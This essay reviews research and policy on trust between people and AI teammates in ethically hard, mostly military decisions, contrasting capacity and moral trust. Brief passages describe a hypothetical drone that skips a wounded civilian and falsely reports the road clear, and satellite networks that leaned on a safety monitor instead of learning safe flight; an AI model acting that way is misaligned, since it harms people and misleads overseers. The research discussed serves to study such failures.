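# Trust between people and AI teammates when decisions are ethically hard

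## What trust in an AI teammate means, and why an ethical dilemma strains it

A human-autonomy team is at least one person and one partly self-directed machine that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The machine, which may be software or a robot, is the AI teammate. Armed forces are particularly interested in such teams because a machine can go where a soldier would be in danger. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes two American projects. The US Army has looked at supply convoys in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. The Air Force's Skyborg programme was meant to provide cheap autonomous drones as partners for crewed fighter jets.

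A team of people and AI works only if the people trust the AI enough to let it do its part. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, in fields from aviation to healthcare, and found that only performance had received more attention than trust. Trusting the AI gets harder when its choices affect who lives and who is hurt.

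### What makes a machine a teammate

In an invented example, a medic and a drone operator are searching for casualties along a road after an attack. Their drone carries one pack of blood, which it can fly to a casualty. It chooses its own route, chooses which heat signatures to inspect more closely, and reports what it finds to the medic. The medic cannot see past the next ridge without the drone, which cannot treat anyone itself.

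The same drone would be ordinary automation if it flew a fixed grid and sent back video. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as performing a narrow task its designers programmed in advance, with no authority to choose the conditions under which it runs. An autonomous machine pursues a goal, makes some decisions without human control, and can respond to situations nobody designed it for.

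They illustrate the difference with a pilot who uses an advanced autopilot without much thought, as one of the plane's controls, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. But the autopilot's behaviour is rigid and easy to check, while the drone has to respond to unscripted threats, and the pilot must believe that it will help when needed.

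Lyons and colleagues concede that the boundary depends on the observer, since all these machines run algorithms. Autonomy alone does not make a machine a teammate. A warehouse cart, for example, may plan its own work without any apparent social relationship to the people around it. The medic's drone counts as a teammate because it directs part of its own work, communicates with the others and shares their task.

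### Levels of autonomy

The drone's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do without human approval. With a person in the loop, the operator approves each delivery of blood before the drone makes it. With a person on the loop, the drone goes ahead while the operator watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, the drone finds a casualty and delivers the blood with no further human involvement. An operator who approves each delivery can decide case by case whether to trust the drone, but one who launches it and then loses contact has to decide before take-off.

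American weapons policy uses the same three categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes how they appear in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rules on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles that find their own way after launch fall into this category. Operators of a supervised weapon can monitor it and halt an attack. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The categories depend mainly on the operator's role, rather than the machine's sophistication, so the same drone could change category when its owners change the rules for using it.

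The directive also requires that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting. Human judgment in this sense does not require manual control. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that people can steer a machine's behaviour, understand it and answer for it.

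None of this is settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The definitions above come from the January 2023 version. Also in June, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

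Experimenters often use a finer scale. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people monitoring four software agents, participants worked at four levels of agent autonomy. At the manual level, the agent detected an object and the person identified it as friendly, neutral or enemy. At the advice level, the agent suggested an identification. At the consent level, the agent marked the object and the person confirmed or changed the mark. At the veto level, the person could review the mark and change it. Under adaptive autonomy, the level would change as conditions changed.

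### Trust, reliance and calibration

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust, which is a person's attitude that the AI teammate will help reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Both conditions matter. The medic would not need to trust the drone's report if she could see the whole road, and she would lose nothing from a false report if no one's life depended on the search.

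Konaev and colleagues define trust more narrowly, as confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. By that definition, people could fully trust a drone that completed every delivery without any regard for the people below. They also distinguish three sources of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and it varies widely. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust comes from experience with the system, including its track record.

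Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI teammate act or following its advice. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. In Lee and See's account, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then affect whether the person acts on it. A medic with three casualties in front of her may send the drone ahead without trusting it much, because she has no hands free. Another medic may search the ditch beside her herself even though she trusts the drone completely.

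People can follow an AI's advice more often without their trust predicting whether they follow it. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants worked with a planner that proposed rerouting an unmanned aircraft. When the planner showed them why, they complied twice as often, but their trust in it no longer correlated with their compliance. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) similarly treats people's trust in an adviser and their intention to use it again as separate outcomes.

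Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the AI teammate and how much trust it deserves. Suppose the drone finds 95 of every 100 casualties by day and 60 of every 100 at dusk. A medic who accepts its all-clear as readily at dusk as by day overtrusts it at dusk. If one bad evening leads her to recheck every stretch of road in full daylight, she undertrusts it. Konaev and colleagues write that too much trust in limited or untested technology leads to overreliance, while too little trust in capable technology leaves it unused and wastes time.

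Good calibration does not guarantee good results. The National Academies point to conflicting findings on whether it improves performance, and one reason is that people and machines may fail on the same cases. The medic and the drone might each judge 100 shapes on a thermal image and get 80 right. If they are wrong about the same 20, the team scores 80 whichever it follows. If their errors never overlap, a medic who knew exactly when to defer would get all 100. Relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person can even make sense when it frees the person for something more important.

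### Capacity trust and moral trust

All these examples are about whether the drone gets its facts right. They involve capacity trust, which is trust that the AI teammate is competent and reliable. Moral trust is trust that it is ethical and sincere. A person can have one without the other. For example, a soldier might think a comrade is an excellent shot but also a liar.

The best-known attempt to measure the two separately in machines is probably the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how they built it. They collected 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and personal trust. They expected the words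 to form two clusters but found four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In a follow-up study, people sorted 32 trust-related words into bins with those labels, and between 51 and 88 percent of people agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged.

The resulting questionnaire, Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), has sixteen items, four for each dimension. Respondents rate the robot from 0 to 7 on words such as "predictable", "competent", "principled" and "candid". The reliable and capable items measure capacity trust, and the ethical and sincere items measure moral trust. Respondents can also answer "Does Not Fit", and do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items, evidently because many people do not think a simple machine could be principled. A later version, with twenty items, adds benevolence and replaces "sincere" with "transparent".

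Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether the scores respond to what a robot does. They recruited 798 people online and kept the answers of 759. Each person rated a robot after reading a short story about it at work, then rated it again after reading how its behaviour had changed. In one story a robot at an airport selects suspicious travellers for pat-downs. A month later it either complies with all the airport's procedures or disregards them.

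Reliable and capable scores moved together, and so did ethical and sincere scores. A statistical search for answers that rise and fall together found the same two groups. But the groups were only partly separate. News about the robot's ethics accounted for 13 to 23 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the subscale, so a robot that disregards procedures seems to be judged somewhat less competent as well. Changes meant to affect how sincere or capable the robot looked had little effect on scores. Malle and Ullman later reported that correlations among the subscales are often above 0.5. The evidence supports two kinds of trust that people can tell apart but that overlap.

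*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale validated by sorting words may not work reliably when people interact with actual robots. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the field largely lacks established standards for checking a new measure.

### Counting behaviour, and who plays the machine

Instead of asking people whether they trust an AI teammate, researchers can observe their behavior. They can count overrides during a mission, such as when a participant in *Teammates Instead of Tools* changes an agent's mark. They can also count delegations, when a person gives the AI teammate a task they could have kept. Some researchers record brain activity or facial expressions instead. Counts show what people do under pressure, which a questionnaire cannot, but they measure reliance rather than trust. An operator who never overrides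 the drone may trust it or may be too busy to check it. Researchers cannot tell from such counts alone whether capacity trust or moral trust changed, or whether trust changed at all.

Average levels of trust can also mislead. The National Academies describe studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people then split into two groups, one with high trust and one with low trust, so the average described hardly anyone.

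Another limit is that in many experiments on human-autonomy teams, the AI teammate is a hidden person. In this setup, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method, someone out of sight types the machine's messages or steers the robot while the participant believes a machine is acting on its own. This lets experimenters stage a lie or an apology without building a system that would produce one. The results are fair evidence of how people react to what they believe is a machine, but weaker evidence of how they would get on with a real one, whose mistakes may be unlike any a person would make.

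Other experiments, like the one with the airport robot, use a written scenario. That study took four minutes and paid participants 40 cents. They had nothing to lose, which Lee and See's definition of trust requires them to have. Laboratory work also dominates the wider field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which were run in laboratories and had limited application to real settings. Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 towards applied, higher-stakes work, although they did not formally grade the quality of the studies they counted.

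### Violations and dilemmas

Suppose the medic's team accepts a rule that the drone must report every casualty it sees, whether soldier or civilian. The drone passes over a wounded civilian to save battery and reports the road clear. This is an ethical violation, which is an act by the AI teammate that breaks a moral rule the team accepts. The medic and the operator may argue about why it happened or how to prevent it, but they agree that the drone did wrong. The airport robot's act was also a violation, because readers learned that it disregarded procedures and heard of no reason that might excuse it. An attempt at trust repair, such as an apology, denial or explanation, usually follows a violation.

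Now suppose the drone finds a wounded soldier from the medic's own unit at one end of the road and two wounded civilians at the other. All three will die without blood, and the drone has only one pack. The soldier will almost certainly live if he gets all of it. Splitting it between the civilians would give each an even chance of living. The expected number of survivors is about one either way, so it does not settle the choice. Some competent medics would put their comrade first, and others would say his uniform should not count. This is an ethical dilemma, meaning a choice in which every option sacrifices something of moral value and competent people disagree on the answer.

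Military work regularly produces such choices. The National Academies note that whether to sacrifice people for broader strategic goals seems central to trusting AI team members in military settings. They also describe a problem that is easy to confuse with a dilemma. An AI system may draw on more information than its human teammate, who may distrust it because its choice looks wrong given what they know. Sharing the information could end that disagreement, but it would not end the one over the blood, because both medics already know the facts.

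A track record helps with questions of fact because people can check the answers. After each search, they walk the road and learn whether the drone missed anyone. After a hundred checked searches, the medic can estimate how likely the next report is to be right and adjust her trust accordingly. Nobody can check the choice between the soldier and the civilians this way. After a hundred such choices, the medics would know what the drone chose and who survived, but they would still disagree about which choices were correct.

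The medic could still use the log to predict the drone's next decision if, for example, it showed that the drone nearly always ignores uniforms. But if she believes that soldiers owe their own comrades first care, she could predict only that the drone will decide wrongly, while her colleague, reading the same log, would find its decisions sound. The facts that go into the decision, such as how many people are wounded and how long they have, can also still be scored. The drone can therefore earn capacity trust in a dilemma, but its past success is no longer enough to earn moral trust.

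An experiment suggests that people's moral trust in an adviser may depend on the advice given. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) to rate a robot or human adviser who recommended either action or inaction. Advisers who recommended action averaged 4.4 out of 7 for moral trust, against 3.8 for those who recommended inaction. The data were about 65 times more likely if the advice affected moral trust than if it did not. Individual ratings varied widely around both averages.

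Capacity trust also shifted. Robots that recommended action scored 5.2, compared with 4.7 for humans who gave the same advice, while robots that recommended inaction scored 3.9, compared with 4.2 for humans. Whether an adviser recommends action or inaction is little evidence of its competence, yet the robots' competence scores differed by more than a point depending on which they recommended. When people face a moral choice, a trust questionnaire may therefore partly measure whether they agree with the recommendation.

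That makes calibration hard to apply, because we can't say that an operator overtrusts or undertrusts the drone unless we know how much trust it deserves. A test can show this for finding casualties by day or at dusk. But two competent operators can disagree about how much trust the drone deserves with the decision about the blood, and no test of its past choices will show that either of them is wrong.

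## The view that trust should track performance and ethics should stay with people

If no test can show how much moral trust a drone deserves, one answer is to stop giving it any. The drone's record should determine how much the medic trusts it to find casualties and carry blood. The medic, or the commander who set the drone's rules, should decide whether the blood goes to the soldier or the civilians, and should answer for the choice.

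This division keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. An inquiry can question a commander and a court can punish her, but it would be meaningless to question or punish a drone. The division also lets people who disagree about ethics use the same machine. Two medics who would allocate the blood differently can both trust the drone to fly where they send it.

### Why calling an AI "ethical" misleads

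In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and two colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (2023) argue that terms such as "ethical AI" lead people to expect ethical behaviour from the machine itself. They argue that this expectation is dangerous if the machine cannot meet it, and that it draws attention away from the people who design, test and use the machine. They prefer the term "responsible use of AI".

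Lyons and colleagues borrow a three-level scale from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. An AI at the operational level has no social awareness and inherits its makers' values. One at the functional level uses encoded rules to respond to morally relevant features of its surroundings. An artificial moral agent could reflect on its own conduct. In 2023, they considered the upper two levels too immature and wrote only about operational AI. Such a system cannot work out which norms apply in a particular place or how circumstances change them, so Lyons and colleagues leave those judgments to people.

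Intentions are another difficulty. People trust each other partly because they believe the other person means well, but an AI may state an intention that it has no authority to act on. Lyons and colleagues imagine a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then drives past because its programmed route does not let it stop. We would call a person who did that callous or dishonest, but the robot simply lacked permission to stop.

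They recommend five ways to make the use of AI more responsible:

- teaching ethics and the basics of AI to developers, commanders and users
- documenting the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it fails
- designing controls around the values of the people who will use them
- adding a monitor that can correct the AI's output
- training people and AI together

The claim about context was a judgement on the AI of 2023, and it might not hold for better systems. The claim about responsibility is more likely to hold, because even a machine with excellent judgement would have no career or liberty to lose.

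### Safe, trusted and ethical use

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, add that people often treat safe, trusted and ethical use as the same thing, although each can occur without the others.

A system can be safe without being trusted. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots, yet a pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off after a single mistake. People can also trust a system that isn't safe. After a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, US crash investigators identified "automation complacency", a form of overtrust, as a major factor.

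An invented case illustrates ethical use without safety or trust. A casualty is bleeding to death where no one can reach him, and the medic has only a barely tested drone. She tells him over the radio that it may well crash, he asks her to try, and she sends it. Sending the drone is right, even though it is unsafe and neither of them trusts it.

The collision system is also an example of the monitor that Lyons and colleagues recommend, which engineers call run time assurance. A simple program that engineers can verify checks the output of something they cannot verify, such as a pilot or a neural network, and overrides it when necessary. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to simulated satellites. The operator chooses which trained network will fly the satellite and sets its safety limits. The monitor checks each manoeuvre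 against 14 constraints, including limits on movement, power and temperature, and the operator can override the network with scripted commands.

When the team trained networks with a monitor but did not penalise them for triggering it, they came to rely on it in risky situations instead of learning to fly safely. The team left studies of operators to future work, so the project shows how to limit a machine but not whether those limits produce well-calibrated trust.

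Moral limits are also harder to write down than physical ones. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a monitor should let a car cut off another driver to avoid a collision. They doubt that anyone could encode an ethical theory precisely enough to settle such cases, so someone has to be available to decide.

### The view in American policy

American policy also places responsibility with people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that commanders and agency heads remain accountable, and that no company may disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Air University's *War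 Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the secretary defines responsible AI as truthful AI used securely and within the law. This standard is lower than the one Lyons and colleagues set, since a lawful decision can still be wrong.

The strategy also makes it harder for trust to track performance. It calls for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and it says officials should clear obstacles to rapid fielding in areas that include testing and certification. A medic who has checked a hundred of the drone's searches may know little about the model that replaces the current one the following month.

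The view would be harder to maintain at higher levels of autonomy. Bloomberg reports that the revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". People would then make their ethical choices before launch, and the machine would settle any dilemma they had not foreseen.

### What does not carry over from human teams

Some of the confusion comes from using the vocabulary of human teams for machines. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that "autonomy", "ethics" and "trust" change meaning on the way:

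- **Autonomy** in a person means governing oneself. In a machine it is a privilege that people grant, and can withdraw, once the machine has shown it can work without supervision.
- **Ethics** in a person means the principles that govern that person's conduct. With machines, the word can refer either to rules for the people who build and use them or to principles built into the machine itself.
- **Trust** in a person rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Machines cannot have the last two as people do, which leaves ability, and in practice that means little more than predictable performance.

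All three words leave out vulnerability. A soldier who relies on a comrade knows that the comrade can also be hurt, shamed or punished. An AI teammate has nothing to lose, and Greenberg and Marble conclude that judgement should belong to those who have something at stake. Instead of calibrating trust, they would compare how reliable people think the machine is with how reliable it has proved, which is calibration for capacity trust alone.

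Greenberg and Marble only partly support the tool view, however. They want designers to give machines enough perception and social understanding to recognise how people can be harmed. They also regard teaming as inherently social, and warn that trying to control everything an autonomous machine does reduces it to a tool and makes it less useful.

### A test with drone missions

In *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues tested how people divide their trust when a decision is moral. They recruited 428 people online to act as drone operators in a simulation. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Others had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a full football stadium, knowing that the wreckage might kill people below.

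Each decision had three options. In one example, participants could choose an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 percent chance of saving 87 or a 48 percent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, while the other two each save about 44. The researchers chose scenarios that had divided people in an earlier test.

Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, in random order. Both experts were simulated characters who gave equally good advice and never made a clearly bad choice. Some participants had advisers, which recommended an option, while others had deciders, which chose an option that the participant could veto. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision and were told in the instructions that they were ultimately responsible either way. They later rated both experts on the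 MDMT.

| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (out of 7) | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust (out of 7) | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Overall trust (out of 7) | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Moral responsibility for harm (out of 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Rejected the expert's choice, decision 1 | 50% | 52% |
| Decision 2 | 49% | 55% |
| Decision 3 | 46% | 39% |
| Decision 4 | 43% | 38% |

Participants considered the AI moderately more capable and the human slightly more morally trustworthy. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, but the difference was statistically significant only for the third and fourth decisions. Across all four, the average rejection rate was 47 percent for the human and 46 percent for the AI.

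Whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on trust or reliance. The researchers call that difference subtle because the participant always had the last word, and they expect that removing the person from the decision could have a larger effect.

These results support the tool view. People can evidently regard a machine as capable without regarding it as equally moral. Participants also placed responsibility largely with people. They held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they worked with, and they gave the AI's programmer and seller responsibility scores of 3.69 and 3.81, well above the AI's own.

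But the participants' behaviour is a problem for this view, because they accepted most of the AI's later choices in life-and-death dilemmas despite trusting it less on moral grounds. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that capacity trust outweighed the lack of moral trust, perhaps because the AI had made no serious mistakes. Yet avoiding obviously bad options is little evidence that it can choose well between a safer option and one that could save more lives. A person who accepts the AI's answer within 30 seconds may carry the responsibility without having made much of a moral decision. The researchers warn that such people could become scapegoats.

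The participants were laypeople in a game, so soldiers with real lives at stake might behave differently. Later work also suggests that the gap in moral trust can change. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than the columnist, which may explain part of its lead. The drone experts in the simulation mostly offered a choice, while GPT-4o could give reasons. Wolff's doctoral dissertation found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advice were across four studies, which fits the near-equal rejection rates in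 the drone missions.

### When users judge the machine anyway

The main objection to the tool view is that people apply moral standards to machines whatever designers tell them. Lyons and colleagues cite much of the evidence themselves. In one set of studies, people blamed a robot more harshly than a human for choosing to rescue two boaters who had caused an accident over the innocent victim. In another, people judged robot nurses more negatively than human ones for forcing medication on a patient. Experiments have also found that when AI teammates break their team's moral rules, the damage to trust is hard to undo.

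Lyons and colleagues treat these reactions as a reason not to call machines ethical, but dropping the label may not stop the reactions. Hobbs and Li describe owners of robot vacuum cleaners who named them, thought of them almost as pets and put up with their odd behaviour. In the drone study, roughly 120 of the 428 participants marked a typical moral item as not fitting the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The paper's counts do not quite add up, but they suggest that most people were willing to rate the AI's morals.

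Defenders of the view can reply that such reactions are mistakes, and that training should remove them. Lyons and colleagues propose exercises that put an AI in morally contentious situations, so that people learn what it will do. This would probably help a medic predict what the drone will do, but they offer no evidence that it would stop her from condemning it. An experiment that Greenberg and Marble cite gives the reply some support. People sent more task-related messages to a partner, human or machine, when they worked with it as a teammate than when they directed it as a tool. Framing can therefore change how people treat a machine, although the experiment measured communication and not moral judgement.

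Redirecting the blame may be more realistic than removing it. When the drone flies past a wounded civilian, the medic's anger is useful if it leads her to ask who wrote the rule and who approved it. The drone study suggests that people already do some of this, since participants blamed the programmer and seller more than the AI.

That doesn't settle whether she will use the drone again. Hobbs and Li reject building ethics into a machine, yet they write that any algorithm meant to resolve ethical dilemmas should match its users' ethical boundaries, because otherwise users will not trust it. They recommend polling users, where practical, before wide deployment. If they are right, users need some moral trust even in a machine that its designers regard purely as a tool.

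## The view that an AI teammate must itself act ethically to be trusted

A group of researchers, most of them at Clemson University or the US Air Force Academy, argues that people will judge an AI teammate's conduct as well as its competence. Designers therefore need to build one that acts ethically, in the group's view.

The view depends on whether people withdraw trust from a machine that breaks their moral rules, and on whether designers can do anything about it. It does not require the drone to have a conscience or deserve punishment.

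### Why competence may not be enough

A machine can look good at its job because it lacks restraint. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines an AI that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never checks for civilians nearby. Another system strikes less often because its designers made it hold back when civilians might die. The second system looks worse if judged by its number of successful strikes, although the laws of war often demand that restraint. Trust also depends on the mission, since a unit fighting another army might highly trust a purely offensive drone that peacekeepers might find deeply untrustworthy.

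Defenders of the tool view could reply that this only shows that too few things were counted as errors. If engineers counted every wrongful strike as an error, the restrained system would score higher on performance, and nobody would need to mention moral trust. That reply is weaker if people react differently to bad conduct and bad work that harm them equally.

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) describes a game that separates violations of performance trust from violations of moral trust. A player and a robot search for hidden objects over ten rounds. Whether the robot is incompetent or selfish, it collects objects that take 100 points from the team, but only the selfish robot adds 100 points to its own score. Any extra loss of trust in the selfish robot must therefore come from its gain at the team's expense.

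A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming*, compared people's reactions to violations of integrity and of competence by an automated teammate. Participants reported significantly less trust after the integrity violations. Their reported trust matched how much they invested in the teammate better than how much they relied on it, so people may keep using a machine they distrust.

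People also have to see a machine as something that can do wrong. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Malle and two colleagues about a military strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. About 72 percent of participants felt comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent facing this choice, but only 51 percent felt comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. Malle's group suggested that the word "drone" calls to mind a passive metal device. If they are right, people will expect more of a machine morally the more it seems like a teammate.

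### How a team forms a shared code

If people will judge the drone by their own moral rules, it needs a way to learn those rules. In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams* (2021), Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues proposed that it learn them from the team. They based their model on a review of research on ethical AI and ethical teamwork, and did not test it on teams.

According to *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), the model covers only teams in which the AI makes at least some decisions itself, has a clear role, and depends on the people as they depend on it.

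Each team member arrives with what Flathmann and colleagues call an ethical ideology, the moral beliefs that influence their work. The people should already have taken courses on the ethical use of AI. The AI should start from a common baseline, and different AI systems may share one ideology for standardisation. As they work, members reveal their beliefs through what they say and how they carry out tasks. A common code emerges from these exchanges and begins to change the members' own beliefs, so the AI must be able to adapt to whichever team it joins. Someone must also check the team's conduct against its own standards and outside regulations.

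Suppose the drone is built with a rule to report every casualty but no rule about how long to search. The medic keeps sending it back to check farmhouses for civilians. After a few missions it starts checking farmhouses without being told to, and she trusts it more because it now searches as she would.

The same process could teach the drone to neglect civilians if its unit has stopped looking for them. Flathmann and colleagues accept that a team will develop a shared code and some mutual trust whether or not it behaves ethically, and that the quality of both depends on the team's ethics. The common baseline and the outside checks would have to prevent the drone from learning such habits, but a unit at the front may go weeks without anyone from outside examining how it searches.

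In a follow-on proposal, *Adaptive Autonomy as a Means for Implementing Shared Ethics in Human-AI Teams*, the AI keeps updating its ethical code by observing the team. Learning this way is also difficult because people's actions are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. If enemy fire forces a medic to leave a wounded civilian, a drone that only watched the medic might wrongly learn that civilians matter less.

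### What happens to trust when the AI breaks the rules

The most direct evidence for this view comes from two studies that Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. In the first, participants responded to scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either followed or violated a set of ethical principles. One principle was proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Kargarnovin and colleagues also list harm to civilians and breaches of non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, among the violations.

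Textor and colleagues found that violations affected both how ethical the AI seemed and how much participants trusted it, but the kind of violation affected only how ethical it seemed. Chen and colleagues summarise the study differently, writing that breaches of proportionality did particular damage to trust.

One explanation is that people consider how serious a wrong is when they judge character but use a simpler test when they decide whom to depend on. The medic may think it much worse for the drone to endanger a civilian than to file a misleading report. From either act, she would learn that it breaks rules when she isn't watching. The study may also have missed a real difference, so this explanation needs more evidence.

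In the second study, participants did a team task with a simulated AI teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised or denied wrongdoing, and they discussed it afterwards in focus groups. They thought worse of the AI and trusted it less, but said they could still trust it to perform tasks. Neither apologies nor denials restored their opinion of the AI or their trust in it. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) followed up this result with forty teams.

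The focus groups seem to have kept some capacity trust after losing moral trust. A medic in that position might still send the drone to a casualty whose location she knows, but refuse to let it choose which stretch of road to search first. On this evidence, the claim that an AI must act ethically to be trusted at all is too strong. An ethical violation seems to reduce the range of work people will give the AI.

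Researchers who view AI as a tool could argue that this division of work supports their view, but the participants adopted it only after the AI had behaved badly. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone missions, where the AI had not misbehaved, people accepted most of its later decisions. Users may therefore reserve moral choices for themselves only after something has gone wrong.

An ethical violation may reduce even capacity trust. *The context of AI transformation* suggests that an AI that seems unethical may also seem to have a performance fault, because developers now treat ethics as a component of their products. That would fit the earlier finding that people rated the airport robot as less competent when it disregarded procedures.

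Flathmann and colleagues offer a practical argument for the view, that ethical AI earns trust and that trust then improves the team's results. A further experiment, led by Schelble, supports the first half of this argument but not the second, at least for individuals. An AI teammate behaved ethically or unethically in each of three missions, and its unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust. Yet trust in the AI and in the human teammate had no significant relationship with how well individuals performed. A commander might still want an ethical drone because it would treat casualties better, whatever its effect on the medic's performance.

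### Pilots as parents

An unethical act may reduce people's trust in an AI teammate more once they consider it mature. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a developing machine and would feel responsible for its behaviour, so an unethical act might not make them trust it less. Once they felt that it had matured, the same act would probably reduce their trust.

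Before trusting the machine again after a violation, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision and to see signs that it was improving or planned to. But they doubted that they would be able to understand its processing. Lopez and colleagues describe the pilots as torn between seeing the AI as a childlike teammate that cannot bear moral responsibility and as an advanced one whose decisions may be too complex to follow. Neither kind of teammate would give a pilot a satisfactory account of its own violation.

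It's also unclear who would decide that a machine has grown up. A child matures gradually in front of the same parents, but a pilot's AI teammate may be replaced with a new model overnight. The pilot could treat the new model as a beginner and forgive too much, or assume it is as mature as the old one before it has shown this.

Wood's proposal gives the human a more permanent responsibility. He argues that soldiers should at first treat autonomous systems whose inner workings they cannot see as handlers treat dogs. A handler works with the dog towards a goal and remains responsible for what it does, however long it has served. Wood calls the comparison a starting point and expects people eventually to regard such machines as authentic collaborators. The pilots' comparison with a child implies more leniency towards a new machine and higher expectations of an older one, since parents expect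 an adult child to answer for his own actions.

In the interviews, 14 people said how they thought they would feel about machines that most of them had probably never flown with. An experiment by Gall and Stanton offers a partial comparison because it recorded how people acted with junior and senior AI teammates. They recruited volunteers through Facebook and analysed data from 31 of them. Each played 24 short rounds of an air-traffic game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate recommended routes. The player always had a rank of two stars. The teammate had one, two or three stars and looked like either a person or a machine. Every version of the teammate made errors at the same rate.

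| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepting recommendations from one-star rather than three-star teammates | Odds 56% higher |
| Accepting recommendations from machine-like rather than human-like teammates | Odds 32% lower |
| Accepting recommendations in hard rather than easy rounds | Odds 57% lower |
| Blame for three-star rather than one-star human-like teammates (7-point scale) | 0.62 points higher |
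| The same difference in blame, hard rounds only | 0.92 points higher |

So players relied more on low-ranking, human-like teammates and blamed them less when things went wrong. One player who blamed a senior teammate wrote that they had "expected more from 3-star agents". Another excused a junior teammate as less experienced and more likely to need skill development. The pilots talked about an immature machine in a similar way.

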